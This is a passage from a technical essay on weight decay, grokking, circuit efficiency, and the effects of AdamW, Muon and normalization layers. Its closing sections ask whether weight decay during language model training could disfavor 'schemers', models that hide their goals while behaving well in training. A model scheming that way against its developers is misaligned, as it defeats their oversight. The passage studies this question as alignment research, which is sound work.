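$$\frac{w_{\text{gen}}}{w_{\text{mem}}} = \left(\frac{P_{\text{mem}}}{P_{\text{gen}}}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

If the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm of the general circuit, the general circuit ends up 4 times as strong for $\kappa = 1$ and 8 times as strong for $\kappa = 1.2$. For $\kappa \ge 2$, the general circuit replaces the memorizing one completely, much as depth favors low rank in linear networks.

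The decay coefficient does not appear in the ratio. In this model, stronger decay lowers the total strength of the circuits and speeds up the change but does not affect their relative strength at the optimum.

Varma and colleagues simulated this model with $\kappa = 1.2$, using two lookup tables as the circuits. Each table's strength was the product of two trainable numbers, and they made the general table slow to learn by starting one of its numbers close to zero. The general table became noticeable only after about 2,500 steps and then replaced the memorizing one, which reproduced the delay. The test loss never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell along with the training loss when both tables could grow equally fast. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are sufficient. Varma and colleagues then tested whether real networks have them by changing the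 size of the training set.

### The critical dataset size

A general circuit for addition gives the right answer for any pair of numbers, so adding a new pair to the training set requires no change to the circuit or its norm. A memorizing circuit usually gets the new pair wrong and has to change, which increases its norm.

Adding training examples can never lower the smallest weight norm at which a network can fit the data, because a network that fits 1,001 examples also fits any 1,000 of them. The norm needed for memorization therefore tends to rise with the number of examples, while the norm needed for the general algorithm stays constant.

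With only a handful of examples, the memorizing circuit should be more efficient than the general one. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient, and above it weight decay favors the general circuit. Nanda and colleagues had sketched a similar argument that the complexity of memorization grows with the data and that of the general solution does not, so the two must cross.

To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks that each had only one kind of circuit. They trained some on addition with random answers, which a network can only memorize. They trained others on large parts of the correct addition table and kept those whose scores came almost entirely from the rotation algorithm. Among networks that produced equally large scores, the norm rose with the number of training examples in those that memorized but not in those that used the rotation algorithm.

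The norms also varied widely between random starting points, especially for memorizing networks. The most efficient memorizing networks had smaller norms than some networks that had learned the general algorithm. The critical size therefore differs from run to run.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If efficiency decides the outcome, a network that has already learned the general algorithm should lose it when the training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks answered every pair correctly, then continued training on a subset of a few hundred to about 1,500 pairs. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect.

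Ungrokking is strong evidence because the network had already learned the general algorithm, so slow learning of that algorithm cannot explain the result. The smaller training set also contained nothing new that could have overwritten the algorithm. Varma and colleagues found a similar transition on most of the nine other tasks they tested.

They also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not change the dataset size at which ungrokking occurs. For modular addition, the curves for different decay coefficients overlapped almost perfectly. Within the tested range, the number of training examples determined which circuit the network ended up using, while weight decay affected how quickly the network changed.

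Near the critical dataset size, the theory allows a lasting mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues looked for one in 200 runs, with ten random starting points at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six runs ended in clear semi-grokking, a delayed rise to partial test accuracy. In the example they show, test accuracy settled at 83%.

Many more runs stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of steps before generalizing fully. One run with 1,532 examples remained at about 55% for ten million steps, until its norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suggest that training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit.

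The starting weights mattered more than the simple theory predicts. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, whereas ungrokking networks ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. In related experiments with small datasets, networks that started from the general solution also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from random weights had evidently failed to find the best available solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept".

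Other experiments suggest that decay strength can affect whether a network generalizes, not only how quickly. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 53, the networks generalized at a decay coefficient of 5 but never at 1. The researchers thought that memorizing the smaller table added so little to the weight penalty that only strong decay could make the general solution preferable. Under Varma and colleagues' theory, the networks with weaker decay may just have needed more training steps.

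Weight decay can also be too strong. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) predicts a critical decay strength above which a network can no longer generalize, and a higher one at which it cannot even fit the training data. Networks trained on modular addition with 84 × 90 combinations of learning rate and decay strength matched the predicted regions.

### The slow drift toward a smaller norm

Circuit efficiency explains which solution weight decay favors, but not the path that training takes to it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that training has two stages when the weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ is small. At first, the weights move almost exactly as they would without decay, until they reach a set of solutions where the loss gradient is zero. Decay then moves them along that set toward a smaller norm, over a much longer time of order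 $1/\lambda$.

The slow stage works like this:

1. Decay pulls the weights straight toward zero.
2. Part of this pull would take the weights off the set of fitting networks. As soon as they leave it, the loss rises, and its gradient pushes them back.
3. The rest of the pull is along the set. The loss does not oppose it, so the weights drift in the direction that reduces the norm fastest without spoiling the fit.
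4. The drift stops where no small movement along the set would reduce the norm.

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$, so a time of $1/\lambda$ is one decay timescale.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches a similar result and gives a very small example. A model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from weights of (−1, 1), the model quickly reaches (0, 2), which fits the example perfectly but ignores the first number. Decay then slowly moves the weights along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. If the decay is weak, the difference between the two weights shrinks by a factor of $e$ in every timescale:

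| Decay timescales after fitting | Weights | Squared norm | Answer to 3 + 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.63, 1.37) | 2.27 | 1.9 |
| 3 | (0.95, 1.05) | 2.00 | 2.85 |

The model's answer on the training example stays at 2 throughout, and by the end the model can add any two numbers. But it generalizes only because addition happens to have the smallest norm of the rules that fit the example. If the true rule had been "double the second number", which fits the example equally well, the early solution would have been correct and the drift would have replaced it with a wrong one. Boursier and colleagues also stress that their theorem concerns optimization and does not by itself imply a better test loss.

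As with Krogh and Hertz's valleys, the endpoint need not have the smallest norm of all fitting networks either.

Boursier and colleagues observed the two stages in matrix completion. They trained a product of two matrices to fill in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries. The product quickly matched the known entries, but it had many large singular values and predicted the missing entries poorly. During the drift, all but three singular values decayed toward zero, and the product approached the true matrix. In a second experiment, a ReLU network with one input and 100 hidden neurons fitted ten points with an irregular curve, then drifted to a simpler curve with few kinks.

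Musat tested the theory on modular addition by removing the fitting stage. In a simulated two-layer network, the output layer always had the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, so the training loss was zero from the start. Only the input layer changed gradually. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, as the input layer arranged the numbers in circles. Reducing the norm was enough to produce both the delay and the structure of the general algorithm.

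Later work supports the predicted timescale. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves a linear model exactly and finds a delay proportional to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}$$

where $\beta$ is the momentum, a setting that controls how strongly past gradients carry over into each step. Raising the momentum from 0 to 0.9 at the same learning rate makes the delay ten times shorter. Kim's experiments on modular addition followed the predicted scaling, and the grid of networks in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* also showed a delay inversely proportional to $\eta\lambda$.

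The total delay can still be much longer than one timescale. Nanda and colleagues' circuit formation phase lasted eight timescales. Weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by a factor of about 3,000 in that time, so the loss gradient must have been counteracting the decay of the weights that the network still needed. Varma and colleagues used the same learning rate and, by default, the same decay coefficient. At those settings, the run that stayed at 55% for ten million steps stayed there for 10,000 timescales.

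Both theorems cover regression with squared error. In classification without weight decay, the weights keep growing, and there are no perfect solutions at finite weights for them to drift along. Nanda's and Varma's experiments used classification tasks, so the theorems apply to them only by analogy.

### Starting with large weights

If grokking is a slow descent from a large weight norm to a small one, starting with larger weights should cause it. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) tested this in *Omnigrok* by multiplying all initial weights by a constant. They also trained networks with the norm held fixed at various values, and found that the training loss was high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss was lowest at an intermediate norm and rose on both sides.

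A network that starts above this intermediate norm can fit the training data without moving far, and then has to wait for decay to shrink its weights. If nothing opposes the decay, going from norm $w_0$ to norm $w_c$ takes

$$\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\eta\lambda}$$

steps. Halving the norm takes about 0.7 timescales. In a small regression task where the initial weights were twice their usual size, the time needed to fit the training data did not depend on the decay coefficient, while the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it. With half the usual size, the networks always generalized quickly.

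Liu and colleagues then produced grokking on tasks where it does not normally occur, using large initial weights and small training sets, such as 1,000 handwritten digits. On 1,000 film reviews, a network with initial weights six times the usual size fitted the training set within 100 steps but began to generalize only after about 1,000 steps. Conversely, holding the weight norm at a small value almost eliminated the delay on an arithmetic task that normally shows grokking.

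*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a similar logarithmic formula and explains why grokking depends on the optimizer. AdamW rescales the gradients, so a network can memorize its data even under strong weight decay. With plain SGD, strong weight decay can outweigh the gradient from the first step, so that the network never reaches the large-norm solution that grokking starts from.

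*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports 14 runs with a real delay between memorization and generalization, and in all of them the weight norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. Networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner, but the norm at memorization had almost no correlation with the time of generalization (0.06). The paper conjectures that the transition comes when the norm has fallen to between 30% and 50% of its value at memorization.

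### Lazy training and feature learning

Changing a network's initial weights affects how it learns as well as its weight norm. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking without giving weight decay a central role. In this account, a network first fits the data through "lazy" training, in which it keeps its randomly initialized features almost unchanged and adjusts only how it combines them, like a linear model. Later it switches to "rich" training and learns new features that suit the task.

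Large weights make a network lazy, meaning that it can fit its training data while barely changing what its neurons compute. For example, if two weights are both 10, raising their product by 1 takes an increase of only about 0.5% in each, but if both are 0.1, each has to become about ten times as large.

Kumar and colleagues expect delayed generalization when the initial features suit the task poorly, the network begins in the lazy regime, and the training set is large enough for eventual generalization but not so large that test loss falls along with training loss. Their evidence includes image classification and one-layer transformers. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) summarizes several changes that move a network out of the lazy regime and also remove the delay, including smaller initial weights, smaller outputs and larger targets.

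The experiments with large initial weights are ambiguous because multiplying the initial weights by six both increases the norm and makes the network lazier. Either change could cause the delay in generalization. Changing the scale of the outputs or targets is a better test, because it can remove the delay without making the initial weights smaller.

The two explanations are compatible if weight decay causes the switch to feature learning. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* proposes how this happens in networks trained with squared error. Weight decay leaves a small error even after the network has memorized the data. This error is relatively largest in the parts of the target that the current features represent poorly, and it causes the network to keep learning better features. In this theory, the decay coefficient still sets the delay, although the change in features improves the predictions.

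### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' best-known run shows that grokking doesn't require weight decay. Liu and colleagues found the same in a regression experiment. They trained a network to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples, with initial weights three times the usual size and no decay, and its test loss still dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. This appears to contradict Boursier and colleagues' statement that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also presents a model in which delayed generalization persists without decay.

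*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers rounding errors as an explanation for why Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to generalize without regularization. The softmax function turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. After a network has fitted its data, its scores keep growing. Once the correct score is about 17 higher than another, the other score's exponential is so small by comparison that adding it to the correct score's exponential makes no difference in the usual 32-bit arithmetic. The computed loss can then be exactly zero, and part of the gradient disappears. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) describes two forms of this "softmax collapse".

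*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* replaces the softmax with a version that remains numerically accurate when the scores are large. Both transformers and simpler networks then generalized on common grokking tasks without any regularization, and without the usual rapid fall in weight norm. Weight decay may therefore help partly because it keeps the scores small enough for the computer to represent the loss accurately. If so, comparing runs with and without weight decay can exaggerate how much the preference for small norms matters.

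In other experiments, the weight norm rises as networks generalize. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) trained "student" networks on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and their L2 norm increased continuously while they generalized. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that some transitions to generalization coincide with unstable training and rapid increases in the norm, and considers the norm's causal role unclear.

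A norm that rises during grokking shows that grokking does not require the weights to shrink. The general solution may still be more efficient, because efficiency is measured by the norm relative to the size of the scores. For example, if the norm of a two-layer network without biases rises by 20% while its scores become four times as large, halving the weights restores the original size of the scores and leaves the norm 40% below its original value. Lyu and Li's theorem describes a pressure toward a smaller norm relative to the scores in classification without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues suggest that this pressure adds to the effect of explicit decay. Testing this would require measuring the scores along with the norm.

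### What remains of the norm account

There is good evidence that weight decay, when present, drives the replacement of memorized answers on small arithmetic tasks, although grokking can occur without it and has other explanations. The delay is inversely proportional to $\eta\lambda$, as the drift theory predicts. Varma and colleagues also predicted ungrokking, in which a network abandons good features it already has, before observing it. Accounts based only on the slow learning of features give no reason to expect ungrokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents circuit efficiency as an explanation of grokking.

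Networks do not always keep the general solution. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes runs in which generalization collapses late in training, in a way that depends on the weight decay coefficient. A steady drift toward a more efficient general circuit would not produce this collapse.

These results also require two clearly separate kinds of solution. Varma and colleagues expect a realistic model to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, so it may show no sudden transition. The delay disappears with enough data. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on at least 60% of the addition table generalized immediately, and so did networks trained on 30% of the much larger table for addition modulo 401.

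### Does the general algorithm also have a shorter description?

Memorizing the answers to 3,830 additions modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits per answer, or roughly 26,000 bits in total. A program for modular addition fits on one short line. Description length therefore favors the general algorithm for the same reason as weight norm, because the description of the memorized answers grows with every example while the program stays the same length. It also predicts a critical dataset size and ungrokking, so grokking alone cannot show which of the two measures training follows.

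The critical size is much larger than description length would predict. If the program takes 100 bits, it is shorter than the list of answers once there are more than about 15 examples. Varma and colleagues' networks stopped using the general algorithm when they still had hundreds of examples, although storing 400 answers takes about 2,700 bits. Training therefore did not favor the solution with the shortest program in an ordinary programming language.

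A code that lists a network's weights gives a very different estimate. With five frequencies, the rotation algorithm needs a sine and a cosine for each of 113 numbers at every frequency, or 1,130 values. At 8 bits each, these values take about 9,000 bits, as many as the answers to about 1,300 examples. This crude calculation ignores the other layers and assumes perfectly efficient memorization, but the result is of the same order as the dataset sizes at which Varma and colleagues saw mixed behavior. Their experiments count against program length as the measure that training follows, but they do not distinguish the weight norm from a code for the weights.

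A better test would be a task whose general rule has a short description but needs a large norm, such as the repeated mixing step of a hash function in a network without loops. Memorization should then remain more efficient up to much larger datasets. One of Power and colleagues' tasks, computing $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, may be a mild example. The formula is short, but their networks failed to generalize within the allotted steps even when trained on 95% of its table. The general solution might need too large a norm, or gradient descent might have trouble finding it.

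## What weight decay does under AdamW, Muon and normalization layers

The theory of circuit efficiency treats weight decay as an L2 penalty added to the loss. But Nanda and colleagues trained their networks with AdamW, and weight decay under AdamW is not equivalent to an L2 penalty. The same is true of Muon. Apte (2026) notes in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* that developers of large language models use AdamW or, increasingly since 2025, Muon. Most of these models also contain normalization layers, which can make the size of a layer's weights irrelevant to its output.

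### Decay outside the loss

For each weight $w$, AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ of the ordinary loss, and another, $v$, of its square. Leaving out two small technical corrections, the update is

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad\quad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} - \eta\lambda\,w_{t-1}$$

The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly the averages change. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ makes the step size depend mainly on the learning rate $\eta$ and hardly at all on the scale of the gradients. The last term is the weight decay, which is called "decoupled" because it is not divided by $\sqrt{v_t}$.

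Adam with an L2 penalty has no separate decay term. The penalty's slope, $\lambda w$, is part of the gradient $g$, so Adam divides it by $\sqrt{v_t}$ with the rest of $g$. With plain SGD, the L2 penalty and decoupled decay are identical, as in the first section's update rule. But Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that no L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay if an optimizer rescales different weights by different amounts.

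Suppose two weights have the same value, but the typical gradient is 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Adam with a weak L2 penalty shrinks the second weight about ten times as fast, while AdamW shrinks both by the same fraction. The difference is larger for a weight that has no effect on the loss. Adam then divides the penalty's gradient by its own magnitude, so the weight moves toward zero by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, whatever $\lambda$ is. With $\eta = 0.0003$, a weight of 0.1 would reach zero in about 330 steps, while AdamW with $\lambda = 0.1$ would shrink it by only about 1%.

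Decoupled decay would still correspond to a penalty if the divisors stayed fixed. Writing $s_i$ for the divisor of weight $i$, Loshchilov and Hutter's result gives the penalty

$$\tfrac12\lambda\sum_i s_i\,w_i^2$$

In the Gaussian code, each weight would then have its own width, narrower for weights with large gradients. But AdamW's divisors change at every step, so no fixed code matches all of training.

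### A cap on the largest weight

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, worked out where AdamW can end up. They assume that every step uses the whole training set, that the learning rate never rises but its sum over all steps is infinite, and that $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$. If the weights converge, they satisfy the first-order conditions for the lowest ordinary loss subject to

$$\max_i |w_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

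The cap comes from a balance between two movements:

1. When the gradient is steady, $m/\sqrt v$ is close to 1 or −1, so the loss moves each weight by about $\eta$ per step.
2. Decay moves the weight back by $\eta\lambda|w|$. At $|w| = 1/\lambda$ this equals $\eta$, and the weight cannot grow any further.
3. Below the cap, a weight can stay at the minimum of the ordinary loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, decay moves a weight of 5 toward zero by $0.5\eta$ per step. If the gradient term pushes it up by $\eta$ on three steps out of four and down by $\eta$ on the fourth, the average push is $0.5\eta$ and cancels the decay.

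An L2 penalty, by contrast, always shifts the minimum. For the loss $\frac12(w-5)^2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, gradient descent with weight decay settles at 4.55. AdamW with a small learning rate settles close to 5, because 5 is below the cap of 10.

A cap also corresponds to a different code, in which all values within the allowed range are equally likely, so a weight of 0.01 takes as many bits as a weight of 9. With a cap of 10 and a rounding step of 0.001, every weight takes 14.3 bits. If several exact solutions lie below the cap, they all have the same length under this code.

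The decay can still move the weights from one exact solution to another. Take the model from the first section, with training input (2, 1) and correct output 2. The gradient for the first weight is always twice the gradient for the second, but AdamW divides out the factor of two, so the gradient part of its update changes both weights by the same amount. Decay gradually removes any initial difference between them, so they end near (0.67, 0.67). Gradient descent with a very weak L2 penalty ends near (0.8, 0.4). Among the exact solutions, AdamW's minimizes the largest weight, while gradient descent's minimizes the L2 norm. On the new input (1, 1), the two solutions output 1.33 and 1.2, respectively.

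Xie and Li tested the cap on a two-layer transformer trained on a small collection of English text, with decay coefficients of 1 and 2. For three settings of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the largest weight stayed within about 1 and 0.5 respectively, as predicted. Without decay, it kept growing. With the common defaults of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the weights exceeded the cap. At that setting, the average of squared gradients takes about 1,000 steps to adapt, and AdamW's steps can be larger than $\eta$ in the meantime. The decay timescale in these runs was shorter, at most about 320 steps.

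Noisy gradients increase $v$ more than $m$, so the typical push is much smaller than $\eta$. Xie and Li therefore think weights are unlikely to reach the cap when the noise is large, as it can be when each step uses a small sample of the data.

### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon averages the gradients of each weight matrix and sets all nonzero singular values of the average to 1, so each update has a spectral norm of at most $\eta$. The same balance as in AdamW applies to the singular values. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that Muon with decoupled decay brings the spectral norm of each matrix down to at most $1/\lambda$. Any excess over $1/\lambda$ shrinks by at least the fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step.

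*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarizes another derivation, by Sfyraki and Wang, in which Muon is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each step, this algorithm finds the point of the allowed region farthest in the downhill direction and moves a small fraction of the way toward it. In Muon, this fraction is $\eta\lambda$, so the decay coefficient sets both the size of the region and how fast the weights move within it.

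When Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier with $\lambda = 2$, all singular values fell below the cap of 0.5 within about 400 steps and stayed there. The caps also held in language models with up to 300 million weights. Many implementations of Muon multiply the update, but not the decay, by a factor that depends on the shape of the matrix. With the factor Apte uses, the cap for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix at $\lambda = 0.1$ rises from 10 to 64.

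A small matrix shows how much the choice of norm matters. Suppose the training data fix three entries at 1 and leave the fourth free:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & x\end{pmatrix}$$

| $x$ | L2 norm | Largest weight | Spectral norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

The L2 norm is smallest at $x = 0$ and the spectral norm at $x = -1$, while the largest weight is the same in all three cases. The nuclear norm, which an L2 penalty on two factors of the matrix would minimize, is smallest at $x = 1$, where the matrix has rank 1. A spectral cap of 1.5 would allow only the matrix at $x = -1$, which has two equal singular values. The spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value, so a second one of the same size doesn't increase it. Muon's cap therefore gives no reason to expect low rank.

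The optimizer also determines the relevant norm when there is no weight decay. Lyu and Li proved that gradient descent on a classifier tends toward a large margin relative to the L2 norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves a counterpart for Adam in which the size of the largest weight replaces the L2 norm. The result for Adam assumes that the weights settle on a direction and that the learning rate falls at a suitable speed.

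### When the scale of the weights has no effect

A normalization layer divides its inputs by a measure of their overall size. If the preceding layer outputs (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54 and the normalized outputs are (0.85, 1.13). Halving that layer's weights changes its outputs to (1.5, 2), which normalize to the same pair. The loss $\mathcal L$ is then scale invariant in those weights $W$:

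$$\mathcal L(cW) = \mathcal L(W)\quad\text{for every } c > 0$$

Representation cost loses its meaning for such weights, because any function they can compute at one norm they can also compute at a norm as close to zero as one likes. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, credit van Laarhoven (2017) with showing that weight decay no longer works as a regularizer in this situation. It changes how fast the network learns:

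1. Lengthening or shortening the weight vector does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector.
2. A perpendicular step of length 0.1 turns a vector of norm 10 by about 0.6 degrees and a vector of norm 5 by about 1.1 degrees.
3. By Pythagoras' theorem, each such step also makes the vector longer. Without decay, the norm grows and the direction changes more and more slowly.
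4. Decay shortens the vector again, which keeps its direction changing.

The effective learning rate measures this speed. For Adam and similar optimizers, it is the learning rate divided by the weight norm, $\eta/\|W\|_2$. For plain SGD, the divisor is the squared norm, because the gradient also grows as scale-invariant weights shrink.

Kosson and colleagues calculated the norm at which growth and decay balance under AdamW, assuming that noise dominates the gradients. For a vector of $n$ weights, the updates add about $\eta^2 n$ to the squared norm per step, and decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. The two are equal when

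$$\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\,n}{2\lambda}}$$

In the reported experiments, the formula predicted the behavior of a variety of real networks well. Once a neuron has reached this balance, its norm depends on the learning rate, the decay coefficient and the number of weights, and gives no information about the complexity of what the neuron computes.

At a learning rate of 0.0003 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives a typical weight of 0.039. Xie and Li's cap would be 10, about 260 times as large, so it would rarely limit a weight. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the weight vector would turn by about 0.1 degrees per step. Quadrupling the decay coefficient would halve the norm and double the angle.

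Once weight norms stabilize under AdamW, each update rotates every neuron's weight vector by the same average angle, while under Adam with an L2 penalty the angle also depends on the size of each neuron's gradients. Kosson and colleagues attribute part of AdamW's advantage to this more even rotation. They also obtained the benefits of weight decay by controlling the rotation directly.

The formula explains why weights keep shrinking late in training, when the learning rate falls but the decay coefficient doesn't. Apte lowered the coefficient in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the ratio $\eta/\lambda$, and with it the norm, roughly constant. With Muon on a model of 932 million weights, ordinary decay reached its best validation loss after 374,000 steps, and Apte's version reached the same loss after 264,000. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) also reports steadier norms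 and better performance with a coefficient proportional to the learning rate. The better models in Apte's comparison ended with larger weights, so the benefit cannot come from small final weights.

Weight decay still seems to help. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared a basic version of Muon with one that applies decay to all weights. The version with decay did much better at all three model sizes, from 124 million to 720 million weights.

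### Matching the effective learning rate

Real transformers are only partly scale invariant, so experiments are needed to measure how much of weight decay's effect comes from the effective learning rate. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained groups of language models with the same starting weights and data order. After a shared warmup, each run followed a different learning rate schedule: standard, steadily rising, steadily falling or oscillating. After every step, Liu and colleagues rescaled the weight matrices so that the effective learning rate matched the reference run. The runs therefore had very different learning rates and weight norms, but the same ratio between them at each step.

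The loss curves nearly coincided. Liu and colleagues measured the average absolute gap between each smoothed curve and its reference, in the same units as the loss:

| Comparison | Average gap in loss |
|---|---|
| Llama, 124 million weights, AdamW | 0.0018 to 0.0026 |
| Same model, Muon | 0.0013 to 0.0025 |
| Same model, Signum (uses only the sign of the averaged gradient) | 0.0016 to 0.0049 |
| Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, 586 million weights | 0.0030 to 0.0041 |
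| Llama, 1.07 billion weights | 0.0020 |
| Llama, 124 million weights, different starting weights | 0.011 |
| Llama, 124 million weights, different order of data | 0.016 |

The median gap over 26 matched comparisons was 0.0025, and every gap was below 0.005. Changing only the random seed made a difference several times as large.

Liu and colleagues tested weight decay more directly by comparing an AdamW run with $\lambda = 0.1$ to a run with no decay and the same learning rate. The loss curves clearly differed. They then let the weights of the run without decay grow freely and adjusted only its learning rate, so that its effective learning rate matched that of the run with decay. The gap between the loss curves fell to 0.0048. Because the weights grew so much, the learning rate had to rise to about 0.04, more than 20 times the normal peak. The reverse experiment, matching a run with decay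 to one without, also worked.

The same approach reproduced the effect of Hyperball, a method that holds each matrix at a fixed norm. After a brief initial disturbance, a Muon run with ordinary weight decay matched a Hyperball run to within 0.0012. Liu and colleagues also fitted a loss-prediction formula to runs without Hyperball and applied it to Hyperball runs. Its typical error was 0.25 with the learning rate as input and 0.021 with the effective learning rate.

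These results also explain why weight decay often raises the loss early in training and lowers it by the end. Without decay, the growing norm reduces the effective learning rate too soon. Decay keeps that rate higher, which speeds up learning but adds noise, so the gain appears in the loss only when the learning rate falls. Liu and colleagues improved on a run with $\lambda = 0.3$ by imitating its norm early on and then letting the norm grow faster. As in Apte's experiment, larger weights late in training went with a lower loss.

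If weight decay affects language models mainly through the effective learning rate, a run with no decay and a higher learning rate should produce much the same model, but with far larger weights. This is a serious problem for the argument that training disfavors schemers because it selects for a low L2 norm.

### What equal loss curves leave open

Liu and colleagues limit their claims to loss and point out that runs with matching loss curves may differ in weights, internal representations or performance on other tasks. An average over all tokens can also hide rare differences. If two models differ by 2.5 in loss on one token in a thousand and agree on all the others, their average losses differ by only 0.0025. Two models with different goals but nearly identical behavior in training could have the same loss curve, so the experiments don't show that weight decay has no influence on goals.

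The scale of some weights also affects what a transformer computes. For instance, halving the matrix that produces the next-token scores halves the differences between those scores. A token whose score is 4 higher than another's is about 55 times as likely, but with a lead of 2 it is only about 7 times as likely. In a block with a residual connection, shrinking the weights makes the block's output smaller relative to the input it is added to. In attention layers, the size of the product of the value and output matrices also matters. Pressure toward smaller norms could still favor some functions over others through these weights.

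Scale invariance therefore cannot fully explain why the loss curves agree. Normalization layers usually include trainable multipliers, called gains, which make the network less scale invariant. Yet in a model that did not normalize the attention queries and keys, holding the gains constant increased the average gap between the curves from 0.0052 to 0.018. Liu and colleagues have no explanation for this. The curves also matched less closely when the learning rate and norm oscillated quickly.

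The largest model in these experiments had 1.07 billion weights, and Liu and colleagues tested only two alternative schedules on it. They compared training with and without weight decay only in the 124-million-weight model.

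## Whether weight decay in language model training can select among solutions

Weight decay could influence which circuits a language model keeps, even if it affects the model's average loss mainly through the effective learning rate. Whether it does depends on how much the weights shrink and on what opposes the shrinkage. Developers of open-weight models publish enough settings to estimate the shrinkage for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Weight decay is far weaker in post-training, the shorter phase that turns the model into an assistant or agent.

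### What selection requires

Weight decay can replace one circuit with another that gives the same outputs only if training lasts long enough for the losing circuit to fade. Call a weight idle if the loss does not depend on it. Over a whole run, decay shrinks an idle weight to a fraction $e^{-n}$ of its size, where

$$n = \lambda \sum_t \eta_t$$

is the number of decay timescales in the run, allowing for changes in the learning rate. After three timescales 5% of the weight remains, and after nine about 0.01%. If a circuit's output depends on the product of two idle weights, the output fades twice as fast.

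The difference in norm must also outweigh any difference in loss, and under AdamW a slight advantage in loss can be enough to keep a circuit from decaying. In the earlier example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a typical weight was 0.039. Decay moves a weight of that size toward zero by $0.0039\eta$ per step, which an average gradient 0.4% as large as the typical gradient can offset. Decay can therefore select only between circuits that are almost equally useful for prediction.

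A schemer and a well-intentioned model that behave identically in training would meet that condition, since their losses are equal. But the difference in their norms must also be large enough to have an effect despite the noise in training. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step of their grokking runs, so their gradients had no sampling noise. Language models train on a different small sample of text at each step, which makes their gradients noisy. The balance between this noise and weight decay largely determines the size of their weights, regardless of what the weights compute.

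### Decay timescales in published training runs

Four recent technical reports give the decay coefficient, learning rate and amount of data for large pretraining runs: *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). All four runs used a coefficient of 0.1. The last two columns are derived from the published settings, assuming that Nemotron 3 Ultra kept its predecessor's batch size.

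| Model | Peak learning rate | Training tokens | Steps | Decay timescales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 0.00045 | 25 trillion | 993,000 | 39 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 0.00025 | 20 trillion | 795,000 | 16 |
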